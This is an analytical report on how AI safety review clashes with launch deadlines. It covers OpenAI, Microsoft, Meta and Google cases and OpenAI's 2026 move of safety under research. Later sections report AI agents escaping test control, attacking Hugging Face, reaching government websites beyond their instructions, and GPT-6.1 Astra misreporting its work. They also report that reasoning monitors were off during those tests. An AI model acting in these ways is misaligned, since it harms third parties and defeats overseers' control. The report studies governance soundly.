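The testing example shows why even a good reviewer might become reluctant to request more testing. Suppose she asks for the other five weeks whenever the first week turns up nothing. Out of 96 requests, the extra testing finds a flaw in five and nothing in the other 91. She will seem to have been wrong about 95 percent of the time, even if asking was the right policy.

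### How common is this?

Rakova and colleagues' interviews are now mainly of historical interest. About 40 percent of their interviewees volunteered for responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and some struggled to get any credit for it in their appraisals. At a separate workshop, several groups recommended that people at many levels be able to veto AI systems, and that a veto take priority over all other considerations.

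Conditions have improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. From 2023 onwards, the studies describe more dedicated jobs, routine testing and formal oversight boards. Some practitioners had good documentation among their performance targets. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had also seen a formal process work, and they generally liked it. A mandatory assessment early in development sent sensitive products to a committee for approval.

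More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This count covers studies from several years, so it doesn't show what share of companies have the problem today. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which gives them good access to the field and a possible interest in how it is portrayed.

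It's also uncertain how far these findings apply to teams that test for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because researchers have mostly studied fairness testing, explainability and documentation. A team working on catastrophic risks may have stronger backing from senior leaders and public commitments, but it may also be delaying a much more valuable launch. It's unclear, too, how well existing oversight covers newer products such as AI agents. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study of developers who build agents, notes that IBM had an AI ethics board at the time, but the study did not directly assess how well the board covered the risks of agents.

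### What if the objection was wrong?

Delays have drawbacks, and executives are right to overrule some objections. While Calder waits, customers go without a better product, and some of them may have a serious use for it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a delay on a much larger scale, a one-year pause in AI development, and lists customers' extra year of waiting for every improvement among the drawbacks.

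In the testing example, five more weeks of testing catches five flaws and delays the 96 clean models by a total of 480 weeks, or 96 weeks per flaw. As a rough guide, the extra testing is worth it if a flawed launch does more harm than 96 weeks of delay. Calder should probably launch and fix the flaw later if the model gives clumsy answers about tax, but it should wait if the flaw could help someone build a biological weapon.

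Aghion and Tirole make the best case for a quick decision in their analysis of urgency. A superior receives a proposal and has to decide how long to check it before approving it anyway. The product will be obsolete at time $T$. Leaving out the discounting of future profits, she should stop checking at the time $S$ when

$$\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h(S)\,(T-S)$$

The left side is what she loses by waiting, since even an unchecked project earns a share $\alpha$ of the full profit. The right side is what she gains, which is her chance of learning the answer at that moment, $h(S)$, times the extra profit from a better choice over the time remaining. If $\alpha$ is one half and she starts with a 5 percent chance per week of learning the answer, a product with less than 20 weeks of life isn't worth checking.

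So an executive who rushes a review may be responding sensibly to a short product life. But in this version of the model, a bad choice only reduces profit. Including harm to other people in the model would justify a longer review, and a chief executive who bears most of the losses from delay but little of that harm will tend to end the review too early.

It makes more sense to judge a decision to refuse more testing time by what people knew when they made it than by how the launch turned out. Of the 96 models that pass a week of testing, 90 have no flaw, so an executive who always refuses more time will usually appear to have been right. He might reasonably overrule the safety head if he has read her report, limits the launch to a few customers and lets the testing continue. He has then taken responsibility for a known risk, and the board can question him about it. But when testing shrinks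 because training ran late, the risk of a flawed launch rises from 1 percent to 6 percent without anyone having to decide that 6 percent is acceptable.

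## What happened when safety review met launch dates, 2022 to 2025?

Between 2022 and 2025, several AI developers released products before their safety reviewers had approved them, rushed the testing, or cut back the teams that did the reviewing. OpenAI's cases are the best documented, largely because Elon Musk sued the company. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, xAI, claimed that it had betrayed its charitable mission. At the trial in spring 2026, former executives and staff testified about OpenAI's launches. Less is known about launches at Microsoft, Meta and Google, perhaps only because their managers have not had to testify about them.

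### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to approve new OpenAI models before release. That year Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, as the American lawmakers Warren and Trahan later pointed out in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

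Microsoft first denied the test had happened. It reversed itself after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. In its second statement, Microsoft said Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the DSB had approved the trial only afterwards.

This was formally a default-hold rule, since the release needed the DSB's approval. But the DSB could only refuse if someone asked it. Microsoft had a copy of the model and a search engine with many users, so it was able to start without asking for approval, even though it helped run the DSB.

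The evidence that the test took place is very good, because Microsoft first denied it and then admitted it. It's less clear why nobody asked the DSB. Microsoft's engineers may have decided to ignore the board, or they may never have thought of a small trial as a release.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, was one of Musk's witnesses. She conceded that the release in India posed little risk and said that she was defending the precedent. The precedent matters because if a product team can skip the review whenever it feels sure that a release is harmless, reviewers will see only the releases that the team already doubts and miss the dangerous ones that it wrongly believes are harmless.

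Microsoft's side also has some merit, because a committee that has to meet before every small trial will slow down a lot of harmless work, and engineers will look for ways around it. A notice period might have been enough here. If Microsoft had told the DSB a week in advance and gone ahead unless someone objected, the precedent would have survived and the trial would have started about a week later.

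The DSB was involved in another dispute that winter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, which are weaker evidence than Microsoft's admission. It isn't clear whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements.

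### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The dispute is about whether the model had to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

In a sworn video deposition, Mira Murati said that Altman had told her, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth when he said it.

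Tasha McCauley, a former director, also accused Altman in her testimony of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes a Business Insider report. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a review. He put this to David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side had hired, and Schizer said that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the lawyer would prove his facts, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, so his answer is an opinion about governance rather than evidence of what OpenAI did.

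Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence on this point, since she took part in the conversation and risked a perjury charge if she lied. But it covers what Altman told her and whether she believed him, and doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo launched without a review. She also now runs an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a commercial interest in how people see OpenAI.

Altman replied in more general terms. In testimony, he rejected Musk's main claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He also defended his overall honesty (Fortune, 2026), and his lawyers complained in a brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" (Tech Brew). In these replies, neither Altman nor his lawyers gave a different account of the conversation with Murati. OpenAI has also argued that the lawsuit was mainly an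 attempt to damage a competitor (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

The jury threw out Musk's suit on 18 May 2026 (Bennett, 2026). That doesn't settle the question about GPT-4 Turbo, because the jurors didn't have to decide whether a particular model had gone to a particular committee. The judge had warned the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks" of AI, ABC News reported.

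If Murati's account is right, the DSB lost its authority before it saw any evidence, when she and Altman discussed whether the rule applied and Altman, who was running the company, said it didn't. Under OpenAI's current rules, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles whether a rule applies, but an executive in Altman's position can go ahead without SAG, so he wouldn't need to claim that the lawyers had cleared a launch.

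### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI unveiled on 13 May 2024, was one of the first big tests of the Preparedness Framework the company had adopted the previous December. Staff had to score the model's risks in several areas, and OpenAI could release it only if no score was above "medium" once safeguards were in place. OpenAI's leaders made the decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), much as they do now.

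That July, The Washington Post cited anonymous employees who said OpenAI had squeezed the tests into one week. Some safety staff felt pressure to hurry so that the company could keep its launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

An OpenAI representative, also unnamed in the article, agreed that time had been short but said that the preparedness team had the full support of top executives. The team had rehearsed the tests so that it could begin as soon as the model was ready. He had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The company denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful.

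The fallback was a good idea because testers can more easily report a problem just before launch if their colleagues still have something to release. But it only helped with problems that testers could find in a week, and it made the launch date harder to move, because OpenAI would release one version or the other whatever they found.

Testers seem to have still been learning something relevant about GPT-4o after its launch, but the evidence doesn't show that a longer test would have stopped the release. OpenAI's safety report, published that August, rated the model medium overall, and the company's rules allowed release at that rating. In September, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said that the early results had rested on incomplete data, and that a later analysis found the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI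 maintained that the release had been safe and within its rules. The published report had also put the model slightly into the medium range for persuasion, so the two accounts may describe the same finding.

The two sides largely agree on the basic facts, unlike in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, and both said the schedule was tight. They disagree about whether one week was enough, and people outside OpenAI can't judge that without knowing which tests the team would have run with more time.

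In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the description of reduced testing wasn't very fair. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster. That explanation is reasonable for tests that took people weeks in 2022 and that a computer can now run in an afternoon, but it's less persuasive for abilities that appear only after an expert has spent weeks trying to misuse the model.

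### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Its leaders, Jan Leike and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure the day after it launched GPT-4o.

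Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. As Obsolete notes, Fortune reported that the team never received the amount of computing power it had been promised.

Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer answer saying it would be fine if the company's safety standards delayed releases. OpenAI described the change to the team as spreading its members across the wider research staff. An AI developer could have good reasons to do that, such as closer contact between safety staff and the people who train the models.

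Accounts differ slightly on when the Superalignment team was disbanded. In Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial, Campbell said she was told at the end of 2024 that her team, AGI Readiness, and the Superalignment team would both be disbanded. But the article carried by the Sun Journal in July 2024 already described the Superalignment team as redistributed, so May 2024 is almost certainly right. Campbell may have been referring to what remained of the team's work, or the reporter may have treated two events as one.

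OpenAI let the members of Campbell's team look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. Musk's lawyers called her to testify, but she was hardly a partisan witness. According to Slashdot's summary, she had supported Altman's return after the directors dismissed him in November 2023 because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. The summary also reports that she thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. She had complained about changes in OpenAI's culture well before she had any part in the lawsuit. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* describes the complaints she made when she resigned.

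The preparedness team, which tested models before release, lost two heads in less than a year. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in early 2025 to work on healthcare products. Obsolete quotes an unnamed former senior employee who said Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all", but a single unnamed source is thin evidence of how much power he had. OpenAI's explanation was that it had brought safety governance together under SAG and divided the technical work among several teams.

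Few other people at OpenAI spoke publicly in 2024, partly for financial reasons. OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticizing the company, and those who did could lose shares they had already earned. Fortune (2024) cites Jacob Hilton, a former employee who said he had signed only to keep his shares, and Kokotajlo, who gave his up so that he could speak. Altman confirmed that the clause existed and said OpenAI had never used it to take anything back. An employee deciding in 2023 whether to talk to a reporter couldn't have been sure of that, so the lack of complaints from that period isn't much evidence that staff were content.

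### Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other groups, leaving about seven people, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest as part of much larger job cuts. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting with the team that October, in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft executive, said the company's top leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't because the pressure hadn't changed.

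Microsoft said it remained committed to responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on it in its product teams and its central Office of Responsible AI, which still set the company's rules. Montgomery gave a similar reason at the meeting, saying the work was moving into the product teams. The recording is good evidence about the pressure but weaker evidence about the effect on any launch, because the team could only advise and the central office remained.

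Moving ethics staff into product teams also has supporters among people who have done the job. Rumman Chowdhury led an AI ethics team at Twitter that worked as an engineering unit within the core product group. In Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, she says her least favorite place for such a team is a separate policy or research arm, because its members have to wait to be invited to product meetings. Her team published a study that found Twitter's algorithm was showing users more right-wing content, a result that a captured team would be unlikely to publish. Still, being in the product group didn't protect the team, which the company dissolved after Musk bought Twitter in 2022.

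In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk assessments, which covered privacy and other possible harms to users. Until then, human reviewers had to approve new features before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them. People would review a project only if it raised new kinds of risk or if the product team asked.

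Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. NPR's documents suggested that the company was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Most of Meta's product changes probably are low-risk, and automating those reviews would give human reviewers more time for dangerous changes. But the plan depends on a questionnaire filled in by the people who want to launch. The reviews were also mostly of features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, not tests of powerful AI models.

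### Models without safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one in mid-April. According to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, the delay broke voluntary commitments Google had made to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. Google's head of product for Gemini said that the model was still an "experimental" release, that Google had already tested its safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

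OpenAI similarly released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying the model was not a "frontier model", although it advertised big improvements over GPT-4o in areas such as coding. Earlier that year, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing a safety report that described it as a frontier model.

The dates are public, so there is little doubt about what was missing and when. Google may have finished every test before launch and been slow to write them up, but without a report, people outside the company couldn't check. In both cases, a label the company chose, "experimental" or "not frontier", determined when its promise to publish applied.

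### How well do the episodes fit the mechanisms?

The table matches each case to the closest of the ways in which a safety team can lose its authority in practice.

| Episode | Reviewers' power on paper | Best evidence | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Approval by the DSB | Microsoft's admission | A release too small to review |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Approval by the DSB, if the rule applied | Murati's sworn testimony | A release said to need no review |
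| GPT-4o, 2024 | Advice | Unnamed staff, partly confirmed by OpenAI | A launch date set before the results |
| Superalignment team, 2023–2024 | None over launches | Leike's public statement | Too little computing power |
| Microsoft's ethics team, 2022–2023 | Advice | Recording of a meeting | Too few staff |
| Meta's risk reviews, 2025 | Approval, until the change | Internal documents | Product teams classify their own risks |
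| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, 2025 | Not public | Publication dates | A label that postpones or removes a duty |

GPT-4o is the closest match to the invented case of Calder, which cut its testing to one week to keep a launch date. The India trial and the two missing reports add evidence that a company can avoid a duty by treating a release as minor, a possibility that interview studies had barely covered. They don't show that anyone chose the label for that purpose.

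The GPT-4 Turbo release fits Calder's case less well. The mechanisms Calder describes can all operate even when everyone is honest, whereas Murati's account involves a chief executive telling a colleague something she believed to be untrue. Requiring the lawyers to give any exemption directly to the reviewers, in writing, might help with that, but better deadlines or more computing power wouldn't.

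The Superalignment team is a poor example of a conflict between safety review and a launch date because it did long-term research and had no launch to hold back. Leike complained about how OpenAI divided its money and attention, which matters for safety but is a separate question from who can delay a release. Microsoft's ethics team is a partial example at best, because nobody has shown that a particular product was worse at launch because the team was gone.

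No episode provides good evidence that a tester softened a result in the hope of getting a product job, or that researchers hid bad results from reviewers. Both would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of evidence isn't strong evidence that they didn't happen. There is also no confirmed case of an executive overruling reviewers who had formally refused a launch. The closest case involved two GPT-4 enhancements that the DSB hadn't approved. In most of the other episodes, the reviewers had too little time, lost their jobs, or were never asked about the launch.

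## What changed when OpenAI put safety under research in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and head of alignment (the work of getting models to act as people intend). She became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became the interim head. Zeff, a reporter at Wired who saw the memo, published the news on 10 July.

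OpenAI's written rules on launches stayed the same after the move. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) still advised, and the chief executive or his designee still decided. But SAG depends on test results and risk assessments from the safety teams, and those teams now reported to an executive who was also responsible for delivering research.

### The lines before and after

| Role | Before July 2026 | Afterwards |
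|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke, manager unconfirmed | Saachi Jain, reporting to Glaese |
| Mia Glaese | Vice president of research and head of alignment | Vice president of research and safety, reporting to Chen |
| Preparedness work | A team under Dylan Scandinaro | A lead for each type of risk, reporting to Jain |
| Advice on launches | SAG | SAG |
| Decision on launches | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee |

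The top line of this chart, which has Glaese reporting to Chen, comes from *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in a small newsletter, aidatumpoint. It fits with the fact that Chen announced Glaese's new role.

Zeff doesn't report who managed Heidecke before the reorganization, so it is unclear whether OpenAI abolished an independent reporting line, as critics of the change often assume. If Heidecke reported directly to the chief executive, the reorganization put at least two managers between the safety head and the person who decides on launches. If he already reported to Chen, safety was already under research and the reorganization added only Glaese between them.

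Some evidence supports the second possibility. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead. If so, at least part of that organization had reported to research before. However, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), listed safety systems, preparedness and alignment as distinct groups when he testified in the Musk trial. He put the number of people working on safety at about 200. Distinct groups can share a boss, so his testimony doesn't settle the question either. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI tied safety more closely to research, and that nobody has shown that safety had an independent reporting line before the change.

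Other people with safety roles left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading SAG in spring 2025, left in July. OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team early in the year. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed the change, and OpenAI confirmed it to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" before leaving in July. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It didn't review launches, so its closure is weak evidence about who could delay one.

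### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and worked on ways to prevent it. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody seems to have lost their job. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to lead the team, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves, according to O'Brien in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*.

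OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Constantin added this reply to her article and acknowledged she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

Both accounts put specialists in charge of separate risks, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team. This matters because someone has to look across all the risks. Suppose Calder uses the same filter to block dangerous requests about biology and about hacking. If the biology lead finds a way around the filter, the cyber lead needs to hear about it. On the Financial Times account, it's less clear whose job it is to make sure that happens. On OpenAI's account, it's Jain's, and SAG should also see the combined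 evidence before a release.

In its reply, OpenAI did at least name the executive to whom this work reported. It hadn't named one before, and its published rules don't specify one. It referred to Jain as "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

### The case for integration

Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI made the change because it was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

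Speed might matter at a developer like Calder. Suppose handing a model from research to a separate safety team takes a week, because the testers need access, computing power and an explanation of how the model works. The handover takes one week in 26 if Calder releases two models a year, but nearly a quarter of the available time if it releases one a month. Testers who have worked alongside the researchers from the start could spend that week testing.

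Early involvement can also matter more than a vote at the end. A safety researcher who sees a model during training can ask for different training data or a different reward while the change is still easy to make. By the go/no-go meeting, the same request could mean repeating weeks of work. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed often had this problem.

Separating safety teams can also create bad feeling. In May 2024, after OpenAI folded its Superalignment team into its wider research staff, several safety experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. Aghion and Tirole's model provides an economic basis for this, since people share less information with someone who can use it to block their project.

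Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same argument about the preparedness work. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together.

I think the best argument for putting safety under research is the accident OpenAI had a few days after the change. In July, its models did serious harm during testing, when no launch was under consideration. A safety head outside research with a veto over launches might have had no occasion to use it. To stop a dangerous test, someone has to know that it's running and have authority over the researchers running it, and Glaese's position could offer both.

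### The case against integration

Glaese now has to weigh safety against research before anyone above her hears of a disagreement. If Calder's safety head raises ten concerns and the research vice president settles seven, the chief executive hears about three. The seven may all have been minor, but he can't check if he never learns of them. If safety had a separate reporting line to him, the heads of safety and research would have to argue in front of him, and a board committee that reads the minutes would see that they had disagreed.

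More frequent releases, Chen's reason for the change, are also a reason against it. They bring more deadlines, so a tester more often has to tell colleagues to wait. If those colleagues' manager also appraises the tester, each of these conversations becomes a little riskier for her. This is true even if she doesn't expect punishment, because the executive who reads her appraisal will also be accountable for the late model.

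The change also fits poorly with the European Commission's code, which calls for an executive outside research and product to monitor severe risks. Chen and Glaese couldn't fill that role because they both run research. OpenAI may have given it to someone else, but there is no such executive in Jain's reporting line below the chief executive, who is responsible for the whole company, including research and product.

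Reorganizing is also disruptive in itself, whatever the new structure. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams working on the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization when the company found that those models had escaped. After a reorganization, staff who depend on personal relationships, as Ali and colleagues' interviewees did, have to rebuild them.

The new structure is easier to criticize than Glaese's appointment. She led alignment before she took over safety, so she may well push harder for caution than an outsider would. But the same reporting line would apply to her successor, who could come from a team that builds products.

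### Decisions before the Hugging Face attack

What matters here about the mid-July attack on Hugging Face is what managers at OpenAI knew beforehand and what they decided.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their worries, so the account has better support than memory alone, although the employees remain anonymous.

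This is the closest match yet to Calder's problem of a launch date that comes before the test results, although OpenAI's deadline seems to have made the testing more dangerous, while Calder's shortened it.

Drawing on details OpenAI released, Not For Private Gain reports that the company's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the attack. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning weren't running on the evaluations involved.

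Each of these decisions looks poor in hindsight, but some were probably reasonable at the time. Server crashes are ordinary at a company that runs thousands of experiments, and staff didn't yet understand what the agents were doing. The executives' response to the employees' warning is harder to excuse, because the employees had identified the problem and the executives' reported answer was about the schedule.

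Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. They also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Brockman had also taken on product responsibilities in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If both accounts are right, an executive with products to launch was also helping to decide how securely OpenAI tested its models. That is a clearer conflict of interest than anything known about Heidecke's reporting line, and moving safety under Glaese wouldn't remove it.

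For information about the decisions in May and June, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI and on anonymous employees. OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate only the week of the attack and gave them only a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months, but in less depth.

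The reorganization and the attack happened within days of each other, but the timing doesn't show that one caused the other. Employees had given their warning, and the habits they complained about had begun, months before Chen's memo became public. The attack could not have prompted the reorganization, because OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible. It is also unclear why Heidecke left. He may have objected to the new structure, lost out in it or just wanted to leave. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* noted at the time that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to launch faster.

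### The pauses in August and September

After the attack, OpenAI slowed down several times. By 25 July, experts were saying that the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own rules called for a temporary halt (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The two-week training pause followed in August. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

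The table sets out who made each decision, as far as public accounts show.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Continue testing after two employees' warning | Top executives, not named |
| 27 June | Let a suspicious evaluation run on | Responders advised it, approval unclear |
| 7 July | Resume cyber evaluations | Not named |
| August | Pause some training, then restart the largest run | Not named |
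| Late September | Pause training of the most advanced models | Not named |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Not named, Jain explained it |

The later decisions, made after safety had moved under research, were more cautious than the earlier ones. Supporters of integration could argue that the move caused this, but other pressures could also explain it. By August, OpenAI had suffered the worst accident in its history and faced public criticism and possible investigations. Any of these could have made its executives more careful under either reporting structure. The effect of the move can't be tested fairly because there is no similar company that had the accident but kept its old structure.

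### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for now. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and authorization, or for telling users accurately what work it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also described a trade-off between a lazy model, which gives up at the first obstacle, and one that never gives up and may do things nobody authorized. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but overstepped too often.

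Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press identifies who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision was up to Altman or someone he had designated. Jain, Glaese or Chen could have recommended it, and the SSC could have required it, though neither report mentions the committee. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. If that's right, it supports integration, because a warning from inside research reached someone who acted on it.

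The decision shows that a company whose safety head reports through research can hold back a model, but not that the safety head could have forced the delay. To show that, we'd need a case in which Jain wanted to wait, the executives above Jain wanted to launch, and Jain prevailed. Here everyone may have agreed. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so a head of product might have wanted to fix it too.

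OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the week that Heidecke's departure became public, even though, as Zeff reported, the company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. Less than three months later, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over broadly similar behavior. OpenAI may have raised its standards after the attack, or the later model's faults may have been worse. Outsiders can't tell which without the test results and the recommendations that went to the chief executive.

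The timing of the announcement doesn't establish OpenAI's motives either. It came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while Altman was publicly supporting slower development. Those circumstances made a delay easier to defend and perhaps even good publicity. But a delay still keeps the model from users, even if it helps the company's reputation. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

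### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims "on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but hasn't yet proved them.

The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has acknowledged that its reasoning monitors weren't running, which supports part of the state's claim about monitoring.

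A safety head with her own line to the board might have forced managers to respond if they were ignoring warnings. If nobody recognized the signs, her independence wouldn't have helped, though better monitoring or closer contact with the researchers might have. The employees' emails suggest that executives ignored at least one general warning, but the confusion over the agents' activity in May and June looks more like a missed sign.

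The state also blames an internal culture that it says puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, made a related criticism when he resigned in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He objects to OpenAI's whole approach, so changing who Jain reports to wouldn't address his criticism.

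The complaint names as defendants both the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee can require a halt, and the company it oversees, whose executives ran the tests. It refers to them together as "OpenAI", and the state's opening allegations don't separate what each knew or which of them could have intervened.

Before the suit, OpenAI publicly accepted some of the facts but described them differently. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the company as calling the attack a "warning shot" and promising stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave. The article doesn't include a direct reply from OpenAI to the lawsuit. On the day the state sued, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside assessors would begin work inside the company.

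The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the court orders fuller disclosure, internal messages could show who received the employees' warnings, who approved the return to testing on 7 July, and whether Heidecke had any say in either.

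## Can a board committee hold the veto?

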